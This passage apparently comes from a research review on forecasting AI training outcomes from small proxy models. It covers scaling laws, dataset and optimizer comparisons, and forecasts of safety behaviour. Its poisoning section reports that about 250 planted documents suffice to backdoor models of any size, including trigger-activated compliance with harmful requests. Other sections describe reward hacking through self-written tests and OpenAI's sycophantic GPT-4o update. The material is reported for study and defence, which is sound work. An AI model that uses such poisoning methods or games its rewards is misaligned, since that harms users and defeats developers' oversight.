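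Tuning mattered more than any other part of the method. When the researchers tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 64, the law was clear but imprecise, and with 256, it was accurate enough to predict the loss of models with 268 million parameters, the largest they tested. Small models are more sensitive to their settings than larger ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A setting that looks important in a small proxy may therefore matter less for the loss of a large model.

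Loss laws have also worked for much larger models. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) cites Bi and colleagues, who accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from proxies trained with a thousandth of the compute.

### Transferring the learning rate

The best learning rate usually changes with model size, so a developer can't simply copy it from a proxy. Maximal update parametrization, or μP, is a set of rules for adjusting it.

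Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. Adam changes every weight by about the learning rate, η, in one step. These changes tend to line up with the inputs instead of cancelling out, so the output of a unit with d inputs changes by an amount proportional to ηd. With the same learning rate, a step would move the outputs 16 times as far in a layer with 4,096 inputs as in one with 256. μP therefore divides the wider layer's rate by 16, for example from 0.008 to 0.0005. It also sets the size of the initial weights according to the network's width. Both adjustments are meant to let every layer learn as fast as it can without becoming unstable, whatever the width. Muon's updates have a fixed largest singular value, so its rate depends only on the ratio of outputs to inputs and stays the same when both grow by the same factor.

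*Tensor Programs V* (2022) showed, in tests on translation, language modelling and image classification, that settings tuned this way on a small model could be nearly optimal for a large one without further tuning. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, extended the rules to Muon and related optimizers. Transfer improved but was not perfect, because μP is exact only for infinitely wide networks. For some optimizers, the best learning rate kept drifting at realistic widths until the researchers added further corrections.

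μP helps a developer find the learning rate with the lowest loss, which may not be the best one for safety. Watts and colleagues found that a higher rate than that reduced forgetting during later fine-tuning.

### Optimizers whose advantage shrinks

Scaling settings incorrectly can make a real advantage disappear, and this may explain a disagreement about the optimizer Muon. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall et al., 2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimizers. It measured speed-up as the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach a given loss, divided by the number the other optimizer needed. Muon and similar optimizers had speed-ups of up to 1.4 in models with 130 million parameters but only about 1.1 at 1.2 billion. A scaling law fitted to these results predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per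 parameter.

Earlier papers often claimed a twofold speed-up over AdamW. Wen and colleagues attribute much of this to poorly tuned baselines, since changing only the learning rate in one widely copied recipe could make AdamW itself twice as fast.

Qiu and colleagues, however, found a speed-up of about 1.4 at every size from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when they scaled the learning rate and weight decay correctly. With incorrect scaling, the speed-up quickly vanished as models grew. To address this problem, Wen and colleagues fitted formulas for how each optimizer's best settings change with size and used them to choose settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models. But they checked those settings with a full search only for AdamW, so Muon's settings may have been less well tuned. The two projects also used different data budgets. Neither trained a 7-billion-parameter model, so neither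 tested the predicted reversal.

Even if the speed-up holds, it is weak evidence of how the models behave later. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the ranking of Muon and AdamW after fine-tuning reversed even though Muon always had the lower pretraining loss.

### Ranking datasets with small models

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with 100 tokens per parameter. It measured how often a small model's results correctly predict which of two datasets will produce the better 1-billion-parameter model, judged by the average score on ten question-answering tests over three seeds.

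Models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two datasets would do better at full size for about 80% of pairs. By the 6ND formula, each one took about 2% of the compute of a full-size run. About 60 of the 300 possible pairs were therefore wrong, though many of these probably involve datasets with similar scores. Eight methods that fitted scaling laws to several sizes did no better for the same compute than ranking the datasets at one size. A ranking can be right even if the small models' scores are far from those of the large ones, and extrapolation adds its own errors.

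Measuring probabilities instead of accuracy also helped. A small model may get nearly every hard question wrong even as the probability it gives to the right answers improves. Using measures like this, Magnusson and colleagues predicted more than 80% of pairs correctly on several tests, including coding tests, with 0.01% of the full-size compute. For some other tests, no proxy was reliable.

Reasoning problems are especially difficult for small models. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy was mostly noise and tended to fall as training continued, while larger models improved steadily. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) presents rBridge, a method that measures a small proxy model's loss on a solution written by a frontier model, instead of having the proxy solve the problem. The method gives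 more weight to tokens the frontier model was confident about, so that the steps of the argument count for more than the formatting.

rBridge correctly ordered 80.8% of pairs of the *DataDecide* datasets for a 1.2-billion-parameter model, using proxies with fewer than 100 million parameters. Other measures needed at least 100 times the compute for the same accuracy. rBridge also used a 1-billion-parameter proxy to predict the scores of 13-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models on six tests, with average errors of about 1.3 to 1.5 points.

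For the largest models, Koh and colleagues fitted the relation between proxy and target on checkpoints from each model's own training run and tested it on other checkpoints from the same run. A developer would therefore need to have trained the large model already to make these predictions. Koh and colleagues also ran a test that is closer to real use, in which they fitted the relation on models trained on one dataset and predicted, with low error, the score of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on another.

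### When the proxy's settings decide the winner

*DataDecide* chose training settings by the same rule for every dataset, as most such comparisons do for fairness. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) object in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that developers tune a full-size model's settings to the dataset they have chosen, so the best dataset is the one that gives the lowest loss after tuning.

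A small change in learning rate can reverse which dataset looks better in a small model. In one study, models with 125 million parameters trained at a common learning rate did better on a standard web dataset than on a version with stricter removal of repeated text. At a slightly higher rate, the stricter version gave better results. Across 23 datasets, rankings from small proxy models trained at standard learning rates had a correlation below 0.75 with rankings from larger, tuned models.

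Their explanation starts from a single step of gradient descent. The change in validation loss is approximately

−η (g_val · g) + ½η² gᵀHg,

where g is the gradient on the training data, g_val is the gradient on the validation data and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the validation loss. The first term measures how well the two gradients agree, and the second measures the harm from overshooting. Suppose g_val · g is 1.0 for dataset X and 0.9 for dataset Y, and gᵀHg is 30 for X and 10 for Y. At a learning rate of 0.001, X lowers the loss more because the second term is negligible. At 0.02, X lowers it by 0.014 and Y by 0.016, so Y wins. The order changes at 0.01.

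Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training proxies at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. This makes the proxies poor models, but in their experiments the proxies' rankings had a correlation above 0.92 with those of the tuned larger models. They also proved, for a simplified kind of network, that small learning rates preserve the order that infinitely wide networks would give. The largest models they trained had 1 billion parameters, and all of them made a single pass over the data.

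Training proxy models at a tiny learning rate works by removing the learning rate's influence, which would be a mistake for some safety-relevant properties. In earlier experiments, memorization during fine-tuning and the loss of refusal training both rose with the learning rate. A proxy trained at a tiny rate would probably underestimate both, and this work does not show that it would rank datasets correctly by either.

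### From loss to particular abilities

Even an accurate forecast of a model's loss does not determine what the model will be able to do. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tests from a project that had reported reliable scaling. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on only 18 of the tests (39%). On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, followed no trend or were too noisy to extrapolate.

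Small changes in method could also reverse a conclusion. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, one pretraining dataset looked better than another when researchers measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on code. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one project's models but improved smoothly in another's.

Some of the irregularity comes from poor measurement. On one test, the second project's models (20 million to 1 billion parameters) showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range. Models with a wider range of losses did show a trend. Lourie, Hu and Cho accept that better techniques may fix some of these problems. Their finding is compatible with the 80% in *DataDecide*, which is about ranking datasets by their average score on ten tests. But most safety forecasts concern one specific behaviour, so they are more like forecasting a single test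 than ranking datasets by average score.

### What proxy runs can't establish

König and colleagues put the problem in terms of cause and effect. Let y be an outcome, such as the rate of refusals. The effect of a change to a recipe is

τ = E[y | recipe with the change] − E[y | recipe without it].

A proxy experiment can measure τ very well for a small model because the researcher controls what changes, which rules out other causes, and can repeat the runs until chance differences average out. But the developer wants to know τ for the large model. Whether the two effects are equal, or related in a known way, is a question of external validity, the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions of the original experiment.

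More proxy runs can't by themselves show whether small-scale results hold at frontier scale. They can make the results for small models more precise, but two theories that make the same predictions at every proxy size may make different ones for larger models. Claiming that a scaling law applies to the full-size model already assumes external validity. König and colleagues conclude that researchers have to check the claim with larger runs. They are most concerned about behaviours that appear only above a certain size, because smaller proxies won't show them.

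Every forecast goes beyond its data, but developers can test how well a law extrapolates by fitting it on their smallest proxies and checking it on their largest, as Lourie, Cho and colleagues did. This is useful evidence, but their models covered a 67-fold range of sizes, and a model with a trillion parameters would be about 3,700 times larger than the largest of them. Loss forecasts have stronger support because loss laws have a record of success in large runs. That makes it reasonable to trust the next loss forecast, at least while the data stays similar. König and colleagues note that several projects found scaling laws that held only while the mix of pretraining data stayed the same. The record for loss doesn't justify the same confidence in forecasts of a safety property that has no such record.

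Researchers also save compute by changing how they train the model instead of using a smaller one. For example, they fine-tune a model on private text for many epochs because they lack the compute to include that text in pretraining. König and colleagues argue that this overestimates how much private text leaks, since a model usually sees each passage once in pretraining and often forgets it.

### Poisoned data at different scales

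Data poisoning is one of the few safety problems that researchers have studied by pretraining models of several sizes from scratch. An attacker adds documents to the training data to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that makes the model behave badly when its input contains a certain trigger phrase. Researchers had previously assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, which would make attacks harder as datasets grow.

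Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a backdoor requires poisoning a constant percentage of the training data as models grow. They used 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not, even though the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. Someone who assumed the smallest models' percentage would hold would have expected the largest to need about 5,400 documents, more than 20 times too many.

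The result holds across a 22-fold range of model sizes when poisoning is measured by the number of poisoned documents instead of their percentage of the training data. A forecaster has to find out which quantity stays constant before using a proxy, and the natural guess, percentage, was wrong here. The result is also limited, because producing gibberish is a simple behaviour and, in a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a different backdoor. However, Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

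Post-training can change how an effect varies with model size. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports on models that learned from planted online discussions to favour one named entity over another. The effect was roughly constant across base models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After identical instruction training, the smallest models kept about 40% of it and the two largest sizes kept less than 15%. Testing only base models would have missed this improvement with size, and testing only the smallest fine-tuned model would have overestimated the risk in larger ones.

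### How safety training scales

An effect can also keep its sign but change greatly in size as models grow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares direct preference optimization, the standard way to train models on pairs of better and worse answers, with a method that presents the pairs in stages. On requests unlike those in training, the staged method produced fewer harmful answers than the standard one, by 1.6 percentage points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, 13 points at 4 billion and 29 points at 8 billion. A developer who tried the staged method only on the smallest model would probably have dropped it. The gap grew mainly because the standard method worked much less well in larger models. Each result comes from one seed, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

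*aiXamine* (2026) compares the overall safety and security scores of released models within the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Scores rose almost in proportion to size up to about 4 billion parameters, but differences in post-training mattered more than size alone. One 14-billion-parameter Qwen model became more robust to attacks when trained on the outputs of a strengthened version of itself, but its robustness collapsed when it was trained on the outputs of a different model, R1. If post-training can change robustness this much at a fixed size, a proxy is useful only when it goes through the same post-training as the full-size model.

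Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, a preprint by a single author, tries to measure how much work it takes to make models of different sizes equally safe. He defines the alignment burden B as the data or compute that a given method needs to bring a given risk below a fixed level, and fits

B(N) = aN^α.

If α is below 1, the burden grows more slowly than the model. In a reanalysis of published data on text classifiers, the compute needed to bring the attack success rate below 10% grew with α = 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). A classifier ten times as large would need about four times as much compute, with a plausible range of 2.6 to 6 times.

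Canale then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using the same recipe at every size. For false answers, α was about −0.05, so larger models needed no more correction than small ones. For models' risky statements about their own dispositions, α was 0.48, so larger models needed more. His results for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) were too uncertain to classify. Fine-tuning quickly removed a planted backdoor if the defender knew the trigger, but ordinary safety training without that knowledge failed at four of the five sizes.

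The exponents for false answers and risky statements also rose towards 1 among the larger models, which is a reason not to extrapolate them. Canale proves that the exponent rises with model size whenever a total burden is the sum of several power laws with different exponents. Suppose the burden is 10N^0.5 + 0.1N^1.5, with N in billions of parameters. The second part contributes only 1% at 1 billion parameters and 9% at 10 billion. A single power law fitted to those two sizes predicts a burden of about 410 at 1,000 billion, but the true value is about 3,480. The second part, which researchers could easily overlook in the proxies, accounts for most of the burden in the large model.

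Published trends for other safety properties are also mixed. According to Canale's survey, larger models were more sycophantic in several experiments, models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters, and resistance to jailbreaks was unrelated to size within families from 7 billion to 70 billion. Emergent misalignment increased with size in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, and extractable memorization usually does too. In one family of models that process images and text, errors from relying on the wording of the question fell from 27.5% to 4.7% between 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, while agreement with misleading users about images rose from 72.4% to 95.3%. Larger models are therefore not consistently safer or less safe, and a developer needs separate evidence for each property.

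### The distance to frontier models

Frontier developers often keep their models' sizes secret, but Qiu and colleagues mention trillion-parameter models trained with Muon, so the table uses that size as a rough reference point.

| Work | What it compared across sizes | Largest model | A trillion parameters is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lourie, Cho and colleagues | Loss | 268 million | 3,700 times |
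| Magnusson and colleagues; Wang and colleagues | Ranking of datasets | 1 billion | 1,000 times |
| Wen and colleagues | Optimizer speed-up | 1.2 billion | 830 times |
| *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* | Planted preferences | 1.3 billion | 770 times |
| Qiu and colleagues | Optimizer speed-up | 1.4 billion | 710 times |
| *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* | Benefit of a safety-training method | 8 billion | 125 times |
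| Souly and colleagues | Documents needed for a backdoor | 13 billion | 77 times |
| Koh and colleagues | Reasoning scores | 32 billion | 31 times |
| Canale | Effort needed for safety training | 72 billion | 14 times |

Parameter counts understate the gap in pretraining. The largest *DataDecide* models were trained on 100 billion tokens, while the largest K2-Horizon model was trained on about 15 trillion. Frontier models may also receive far more reinforcement learning than any proxy in the table, which could affect refusals and misaligned behaviour more than extra pretraining does.

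The experiments closest to frontier size also have the least control over pretraining. Canale fine-tuned existing models, so his results show how released models respond to safety training but not what effect a different pretraining recipe would have had. Koh and colleagues followed large models trained on one dataset. Souly and colleagues pretrained every model themselves and repeated each condition with three seeds. Their study is the strongest evidence here that a safety result holds in larger models, but it covers only one kind of attack and models of up to 13 billion parameters.

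## Attempts to forecast behaviour before training

Researchers in several projects have forecast the results of particular training runs and then compared their forecasts with the trained models. Some used only the recipe's settings and records of earlier runs. Others also had the starting model and the fine-tuning data, and a few waited until the run had begun. Waiting gives a forecaster more evidence but leaves the developer less chance to change the recipe.

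### Loss from recipe settings

Li and Liu (2026), in *Meta Models*, forecast loss from a table of past training runs. Each row lists a run's settings, how far the run had got and the loss at that point. They give the table to TabPFN, a network pretrained to make predictions from tables, and use it to predict the loss for a row with new settings.

On runs from Wen and colleagues' comparison of optimizers, the forecasts of final loss were off by 0.008 on average for models of familiar sizes, compared with 0.029 for a fitted scaling law. An error of 0.008 is about the same as the spread between seeds reported earlier for a 300-million-parameter model, so there may be little room for improvement. For models larger than any in the table, most of the advantage disappeared, with average errors of 0.018 for the forecasts and 0.021 for the scaling law.

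When Li and Liu used TabPFN to forecast loss curves for the larger *DataDecide* models, the error rose nearly eightfold if they left out which dataset each model was trained on. This gives only limited support to Betker's view that the dataset decides everything, because *DataDecide* used one rule to choose the settings for every dataset. Apart from the dataset and model size, little differed between the recipes. The table given to TabPFN also included smaller models trained on each dataset, so it wasn't tested on forecasting the effect of a new one.

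TabPFN also predicted benchmark accuracy and the overall size of the weights and gradients. Neither these forecasts nor the loss forecasts concern the model's conduct.

### Injecting a dataset into the starting model

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to forecast the hidden effects of harmless-looking data, including the kind seen in subliminal learning. Their method needs the starting model and the dataset but no training:

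1. Run each training example through the starting model. At every layer, record the hidden state (the list of numbers the layer computes) for the example's last token.
2. Average the hidden states over all the examples, which gives one vector h for each layer.
3. Ask the model a test question, such as what its favourite animal is, and add a multiple of h to its own hidden states a at every layer, so that they become a + αh.
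4. Sample ten answers to each question. The share that shows the behaviour is the forecast.

They expect h to contain a faint trace of whatever the examples have in common, and a large enough α should make that trace visible in the answers.

The main test used text from models instructed to love pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the UK, with anything that seemed related to the preference filtered out. The table shows how often a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model named each favourite.

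| Favourite | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |

A keyword search and a reading by GPT-4o found nothing in any of these datasets. The injection method predicted the right direction in three cases and came close to the true figure in two. However, it greatly underestimated the effect for Reagan and predicted an increase for New York, whereas fine-tuning almost eliminated that preference. Its average error was 40.5 points, compared with 46 for a prediction of no change.

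The safety results are no stronger. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same model separately on four datasets: two of harmless instructions, one of secure code and one of insecure code. The share of unsafe answers to 200 attack prompts was 40.75% before fine-tuning and between 41.85% and 47.85% afterwards. The method correctly predicted an increase each time, but its average error was 4.0 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for predicting no change.

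The forecast also depends on α. For Reagan, values of 1 and 2 gave forecasts of roughly 15% to 21%, but at 3 the model began to produce nonsense and the forecast fell. Wang and colleagues say both that they chose the α with the best result and that they chose the largest α that keeps the text coherent. A developer could apply only the second rule before training.

The method took about 450 seconds on one GPU for the Qwen model, while fine-tuning took 28 to 42 minutes. For a model of this size, a developer who has an extra half-hour would learn more by fine-tuning it and testing the result.

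### Projecting data onto a trait

Developers can use persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and co-authors introduced in 2025, to check a dataset for one trait at a time. The developer describes the trait, such as sycophancy or malice, in words, and software finds a direction in the model's hidden states that corresponds to it. The usual way to find such a direction is to average the hidden states for answers that show the trait and subtract the average for answers that don't.

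The projection of a training example with hidden state h onto that direction is

(h · v) / ‖v‖.

If v is (3, 4) and h is (2, 1), the projection of h onto v is (6 + 4)/5 = 2. This number means little by itself, so it helps to compare it with the projection for the model's own answer to the same prompt. If that answer has a hidden state of (1, 0), its projection is 0.6. The training example's projection is higher, so training on it should push the model towards the trait.

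*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that these projections can flag both whole datasets and single examples that would induce a trait. A developer could then remove those examples. The survey also reports that personality changes during fine-tuning correlate strongly with movement along the vector. Developers can use that correlation for monitoring but not for forecasting, because they can't measure the movement until training has begun.

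### Having a language model read the data

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) tested forecasts on a much larger scale, with more than 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes such as deception and sycophancy. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will increase one failure mode significantly more than harmless fine-tuning would. The main test used 426 questions about the five most capable models and nine datasets, none of which appeared in the examples used to fit the forecaster.

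Their forecaster combines four numbers:

- how often the failure mode emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs;
- a rating of how coherently the data pushes towards it, based on a report by GPT-5, which can search the whole dataset;
- the highest such rating for any failure mode, as a sign of broad corruption;
- how often the starting model already chooses the misaligned answer.

A logistic regression fitted to earlier outcomes turns these into a probability.

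The forecaster reached an AUROC of 0.80, meaning that it ranks a randomly chosen case in which the failure emerged above one in which it didn't 80% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1. Frontier language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when asked directly for a forecast.

AUROC measures only how well a forecaster ranks cases, and a good ranking can still produce many false alarms. The forecaster was right about 70% of the time on a test with equal numbers of both outcomes, but failures emerged in only 22% of the original cases. At that rate, about 40% of its warnings would be correct, assuming it is equally accurate on both kinds of case. The average squared error of its probabilities was 0.134, compared with 0.173 for answering "22%" every time.

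Reading the data gave far better predictions than testing the starting model, whose failure rate predicted behaviour with an AUROC of only 0.41. This fits the weaker reading of Betker's claim, that data matters more than the other choices. But Chen and colleagues used a single set of hyperparameters for each model, so their results can't show how much those settings matter.

The outcomes also came from multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect how a model behaves in conversation. When Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to filter a chat dataset, fine-tuning on the remaining data caused less misalignment on these questions in all four models tested. In simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

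Forecasters can also try to predict which test questions will bring out misaligned answers. Zhang and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity on each question before narrow fine-tuning and measured it along 150 random directions. They then fitted a regression that used these measurements to predict each question's alignment score after fine-tuning.

Forecasts of behaviour made before training may mainly reflect which prompts have responses that are easy to shift. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) estimates from the starting weights how the first training step will change a model's responses to each prompt. In fine-tuning runs with three seeds, these estimates predicted where the responses moved. But an estimate for one dataset predicted the changes from training on another nearly as well, even though one of the two was an educational control.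 Most of the predictive power therefore came from the prompts rather than from any harmful intent in the data.

### When reward hacking takes over

Reward hacking means earning a high score in reinforcement learning without doing the intended task. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied it with programming problems in which a model could write its own test function and receive full reward for passing it. They forecast the onset of hacking, defined as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts are hacks.

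The starting model's hacking rate was a poor guide to the onset. In one comparison, the model that hacked more at first took much longer to reach the threshold. Deng and colleagues therefore simulate the whole run:

1. Sample many attempts from the starting model. For each problem, estimate the probability of a correct solution, a hack or anything else.
2. Use completed runs of a small model to learn how rewarding an attempt at one problem changes the probabilities for all the others.
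3. Follow the planned recipe, drawing random attempts at each step and updating the probabilities by an amount that depends on the learning rate.
4. Repeat the simulation 100 times to get a distribution of onset steps.

The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to forecast the median onset for eight recipes for training a 4-billion-parameter model. The recipes differed in problem order, the number of attempts at each problem and the learning rate. To check the forecasts, they ran each recipe with ten seeds. The forecasts were off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between forecast and actual onsets was 0.85.

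As a baseline, they estimated each median from five of the real runs and compared it with the other five. This estimate was off by 23.5%, because the onset varies so much between seeds that five runs give an unreliable median. The simulator's advantage was smaller for early onsets, which matter most to someone choosing a safe stopping point. Its error score for the step by which a fifth of runs have started hacking was 0.079, compared with 0.083 for the five real runs.

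Only one of the eight recipes had a different learning rate. Its forecast had no error, probably because hacking never took over within the planned training, in which case the final step counts as the onset. Without that recipe, the average error is 12.9%.

Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose four new orderings of the same problems. In real training, hacking became dominant 97% later on average with these orderings than with four standard ones. Starting with the easy problems, a common practice, led to earlier hacking than many of the alternatives. Every ordering contained the same problems, so a list of the training data would not have been enough to predict these differences.

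### Forecasts during a run

According to Barez and colleagues, Abahana and co-authors (2026) predict reward hacking during reinforcement learning from human feedback. They define hacking as the reward rising while quality for human users falls. Their forecaster uses how uncertain the reward model is, how far the trained model has drifted and how varied its outputs are. Its ROC-AUC (another name for AUROC) is 0.82, so it would rank a case that leads to hacking above one that doesn't about 82% of the time. By the time of the warning, the developer has already chosen the training recipe, but could still stop the run or return to an earlier checkpoint.

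Li and Liu's forecast for the Marin Hero Run, a public training run of a 535-billion-parameter model, suggests how much early observations of a run can help predict its later loss. On 25 August 2026, they fixed a forecast made with TabPFN, using data from four smaller runs and the first 3.8% of the large one. Over the next 14 checkpoints, its average error was 0.022, compared with 0.058 for the Marin project's own scaling law. Without the early observations from the large run, TabPFN's error was 0.079, worse than the scaling law's. The comparison covers only the first 14.6% of training.

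Li and Liu committed to that forecast before they could see the results, which is rare in research on early warnings. Barez and colleagues point out that in nearly all the work on internal warning signs, researchers found the sign in a finished model and then traced it back through saved checkpoints. A sign chosen this way may not predict the outcome of another training run.

### Untested settings and unnamed behaviours

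The projects differ in which parts of the recipe they varied when they checked their forecasts.

| Work | Forecast | What varied |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Liu | Loss | Optimizer, learning rate, batch size, dataset, model size |
| Wang and colleagues | Preferences and unsafe answers | Dataset, starting model |
| Chen and colleagues | 16 failure modes | Dataset, starting model |
| *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* | Changes on test prompts | Dataset, seed |
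| Deng and colleagues | Onset of reward hacking | Learning rate, problem order, attempts per problem, model size, seed |

None of them tested whether a forecast of behaviour still holds when the optimizer changes. Data injection and persona-vector projections don't take the learning rate or the random seed into account. They would therefore give the same forecast for both of Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code versions of GPT-4o, although the one trained at the lower learning rate was much less misaligned. A forecaster that outputs probabilities, as Chen and colleagues' does, could in principle allow for differences between seeds, but fitting it properly would require repeated runs of the same recipe.

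All the forecasts of behaviour also require someone to name the behaviour first. Wang and colleagues ask about particular favourites, and a persona vector starts from a description of a trait. Deng and colleagues studied two known loopholes, so their simulator would have no separate category for a new kind of hack. Before Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, few people would have thought to check whether a coding dataset could make a model hostile.

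Data injection might allow a more open search, in which a developer lets the altered model talk freely and looks for anything strange, but Wang and colleagues tested only specific behaviours. Chen and colleagues suggest leaving some failure modes out when fitting their forecaster, then checking whether its rating for broad corruption still gives a warning. Across their datasets, that rating correlated at 0.79 with the number of failure modes that emerged, so it might warn of a problem even when it can't identify the behaviour.

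## What developers learned from unexpected behaviour in released models

Developers sometimes discover a behaviour that nobody thought to test for only after millions of people have used the model. OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two such behaviours, and of a training error that may have affected its models. These cases involve training at a scale that outside researchers can't match. But OpenAI was reporting on its own products and chose which cases to publish, so the cases don't show how often training recipes produce unexpected behaviour. They also mostly lack a control run, which is a second model trained the same way except for the suspected cause.

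### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the updated model flattered them absurdly. It also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

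For updates like this, engineers often test many small adjustments to post-training separately and then combine them in one model. The April changes were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

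Changes that seem harmless individually can add up to a bad result. Suppose, as an invented example, that the main reward gives a frank answer 1 point more than a flattering one, and that each of three changes reduces this lead by 0.4 points. The frank answer still scores 0.6 points higher with any one change and 0.2 higher with any two. With all three, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher, and reinforcement learning starts to make flattery more likely.

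OpenAI's checks before launch missed the effect for different reasons:

- Tests on fixed sets of questions generally gave good results, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy.
- The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.
- In A/B tests, which give the new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions.

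For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. They report that users preferred this version to the other candidates and were more likely to return to it daily. They also report that, before the launch, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the version's sycophancy. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside that testing.

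OpenAI's confidence about the cause also varied. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer report called its explanation an "early assessment" and said only that each change may have contributed. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Employees were more definite, telling Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. Neither OpenAI's reports nor the employees' account mentions retraining the model without the new reward, which would have been the most direct test.

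The April changes can't explain all of the sycophancy. OpenAI went back to a version from March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them.

### The goblins

The second case was mostly harmless, and OpenAI found stronger evidence of its cause. In November 2025, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) says that this did not seem especially alarming at the time. The company investigated further after a bigger increase with GPT-5.4.

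ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and one, called Nerdy, had instructions to be playful and avoid self-seriousness. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Its rate of goblin mentions per response was about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions could account for some of this, so OpenAI also looked at the reward used to train the model to follow them. It compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward for a Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers containing either word.

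That reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet a third of the mentions came from responses without them. OpenAI tracked the word over training and found that mentions grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions. The two rates could still be very different. For example, mentions might triple from 2% to 6% of responses with the instructions and from 0.02% to 0.06% of responses without them.

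OpenAI suggests that the habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures could spread in two ways. Reinforcement learning doesn't reliably confine a behaviour to the setting in which it was rewarded, and developers also reuse a model's answers as fine-tuning data. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related habits. In March 2026 the company retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward that had encouraged the habit, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and mentions rose again with that model, although it never had a Nerdy personality. As a workaround, OpenAI told the model in Codex, its coding tool, not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. *ChatGPT's goblin obsession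 may be hilarious*, published by The Decoder, quotes the instruction.

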